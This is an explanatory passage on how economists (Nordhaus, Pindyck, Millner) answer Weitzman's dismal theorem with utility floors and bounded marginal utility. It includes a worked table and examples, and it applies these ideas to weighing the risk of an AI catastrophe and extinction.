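Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to treating near-zero consumption as infinitely bad, as Weitzman's original utility function does, and would treat it as extremely bad instead. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and people could deflect it for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's function, they should pay however small the chance of a collision is, even if it is one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thinks that societies do tolerate tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is extremely expensive.

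He also distinguishes cases by whether the best decision settles as people consider rarer and rarer events. Officials deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings might choose 100 metres if they plan for earthquakes that happen once a century. If that distance hardly changes when they include rarer earthquakes, they can ignore the extremes. Under the dismal theorem, it would keep growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and no best distance would exist. In intermediate cases, the answer settles, but only after people include very rare events. A utility floor ensures that expected utility settles, but very unlikely disasters may still account for much of it.

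Nordhaus also points out that a terrible outcome affects the choice between policies only if some available policy changes its probability or severity. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, the harm they would do is the same under every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, puts the limit on marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption. This also limits how low utility can fall, because consumption can fall only to zero and each unit lost has a finite value. He suggests basing the limit on the value of a statistical life, or on some large multiple of it if a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing.

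In Pindyck's simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. With γ = 2, the marginal utility of consumption is (1 + T)², which is 1 today. The table, calculated from his formulas, shows average marginal utility if it stops rising once consumption falls to a given level.

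| Consumption level where marginal utility stops rising | Average with a thin tail | Average with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of normal | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

The two lowest levels before "no limit" are Weitzman's floors for λ at 100 and 1,000. Moving from the first to the second multiplies the fat-tailed average by almost five but does not visibly change the thin-tailed average. If the limit applies at 17% of normal consumption, the thin-tailed distribution is more worrying because it makes moderately severe warming more likely. Pindyck also concludes that either distribution can justify more spending, depending on the limit.

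So the size of the worst-case loss matters most when extreme disasters are not very rare. Someone could be vague about it if they believe that the probability of an AI catastrophe shrinks quickly with its severity, but not if they think the worst outcomes are almost as likely as milder ones.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, agrees that a floor removes the infinity, but disputes Weitzman's claim that the result must remain huge. He uses a smooth utility function in which a constant, ν, keeps marginal utility finite even at zero consumption. In his fat-tailed example, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1. When ν is above 1, the value is of ordinary size and barely changes, so someone who can defend a ν in that range doesn't need to know it precisely.

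Millner also argues that policy choices are less sensitive to rare disasters than estimates of welfare are. He relies on a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, which states that if utility is bounded and one policy is better than another, changing what happens in a sufficiently unlikely event cannot reverse the ranking. He concludes that with even a very low floor, the dismal theorem no longer matters for choosing policies.

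Chichilnisky's theorem guarantees that people can ignore sufficiently unlikely disasters, but they have to know the floor on utility to decide which ones. Suppose one policy beats another by 0.01 and all utilities lie between −9 and 1. Changing the outcomes of an event can shift the difference between the policies by at most 20 times the event's probability, so events with a probability below 0.05% cannot reverse the ranking. If the floor is −9,999 instead, only events less likely than one in two million are certain not to reverse it.

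### Whose utility has the floor

Decisions about AI affect everyone, so the relevant utility function has to combine many people's preferences. Millner shows that the combined function can lack a lower bound even if every individual's utility function has one.

In his example, people differ in how strongly they fear low consumption. Each person's utility has a minimum, but there is no limit to how low these minimums go across the population. Very fearful people are rare, but their utilities can fall so far that they dominate the average. Social welfare then falls without limit before consumption reaches zero. This requires an idealized population with no most fearful member. In a finite population, one of the minimums is the lowest, so total utility is finite, but a few unusually risk-averse people could still largely determine it.

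The size of the loss also depends on how we count people who would never be born. *Classical utilitarianism* adds up everyone's utility, so preventing a future life loses all the utility it would have contained. Millner favours *critical-level utilitarianism*, under which an extra person improves the world only by the amount their utility exceeds a fixed level.

Suppose a life today scores 6, a life after success scores 7, and the population is the same size in both cases. Under classical utilitarianism, the loss from extinction is six times the gain from success, so the break-even probability of extinction is 1/7, or about 14%. With a critical level of 3, each life today contributes 3 and each life after success contributes 4. The loss is then only three times the gain, and the break-even probability rises to 25%, even though each life's score is the same as before.
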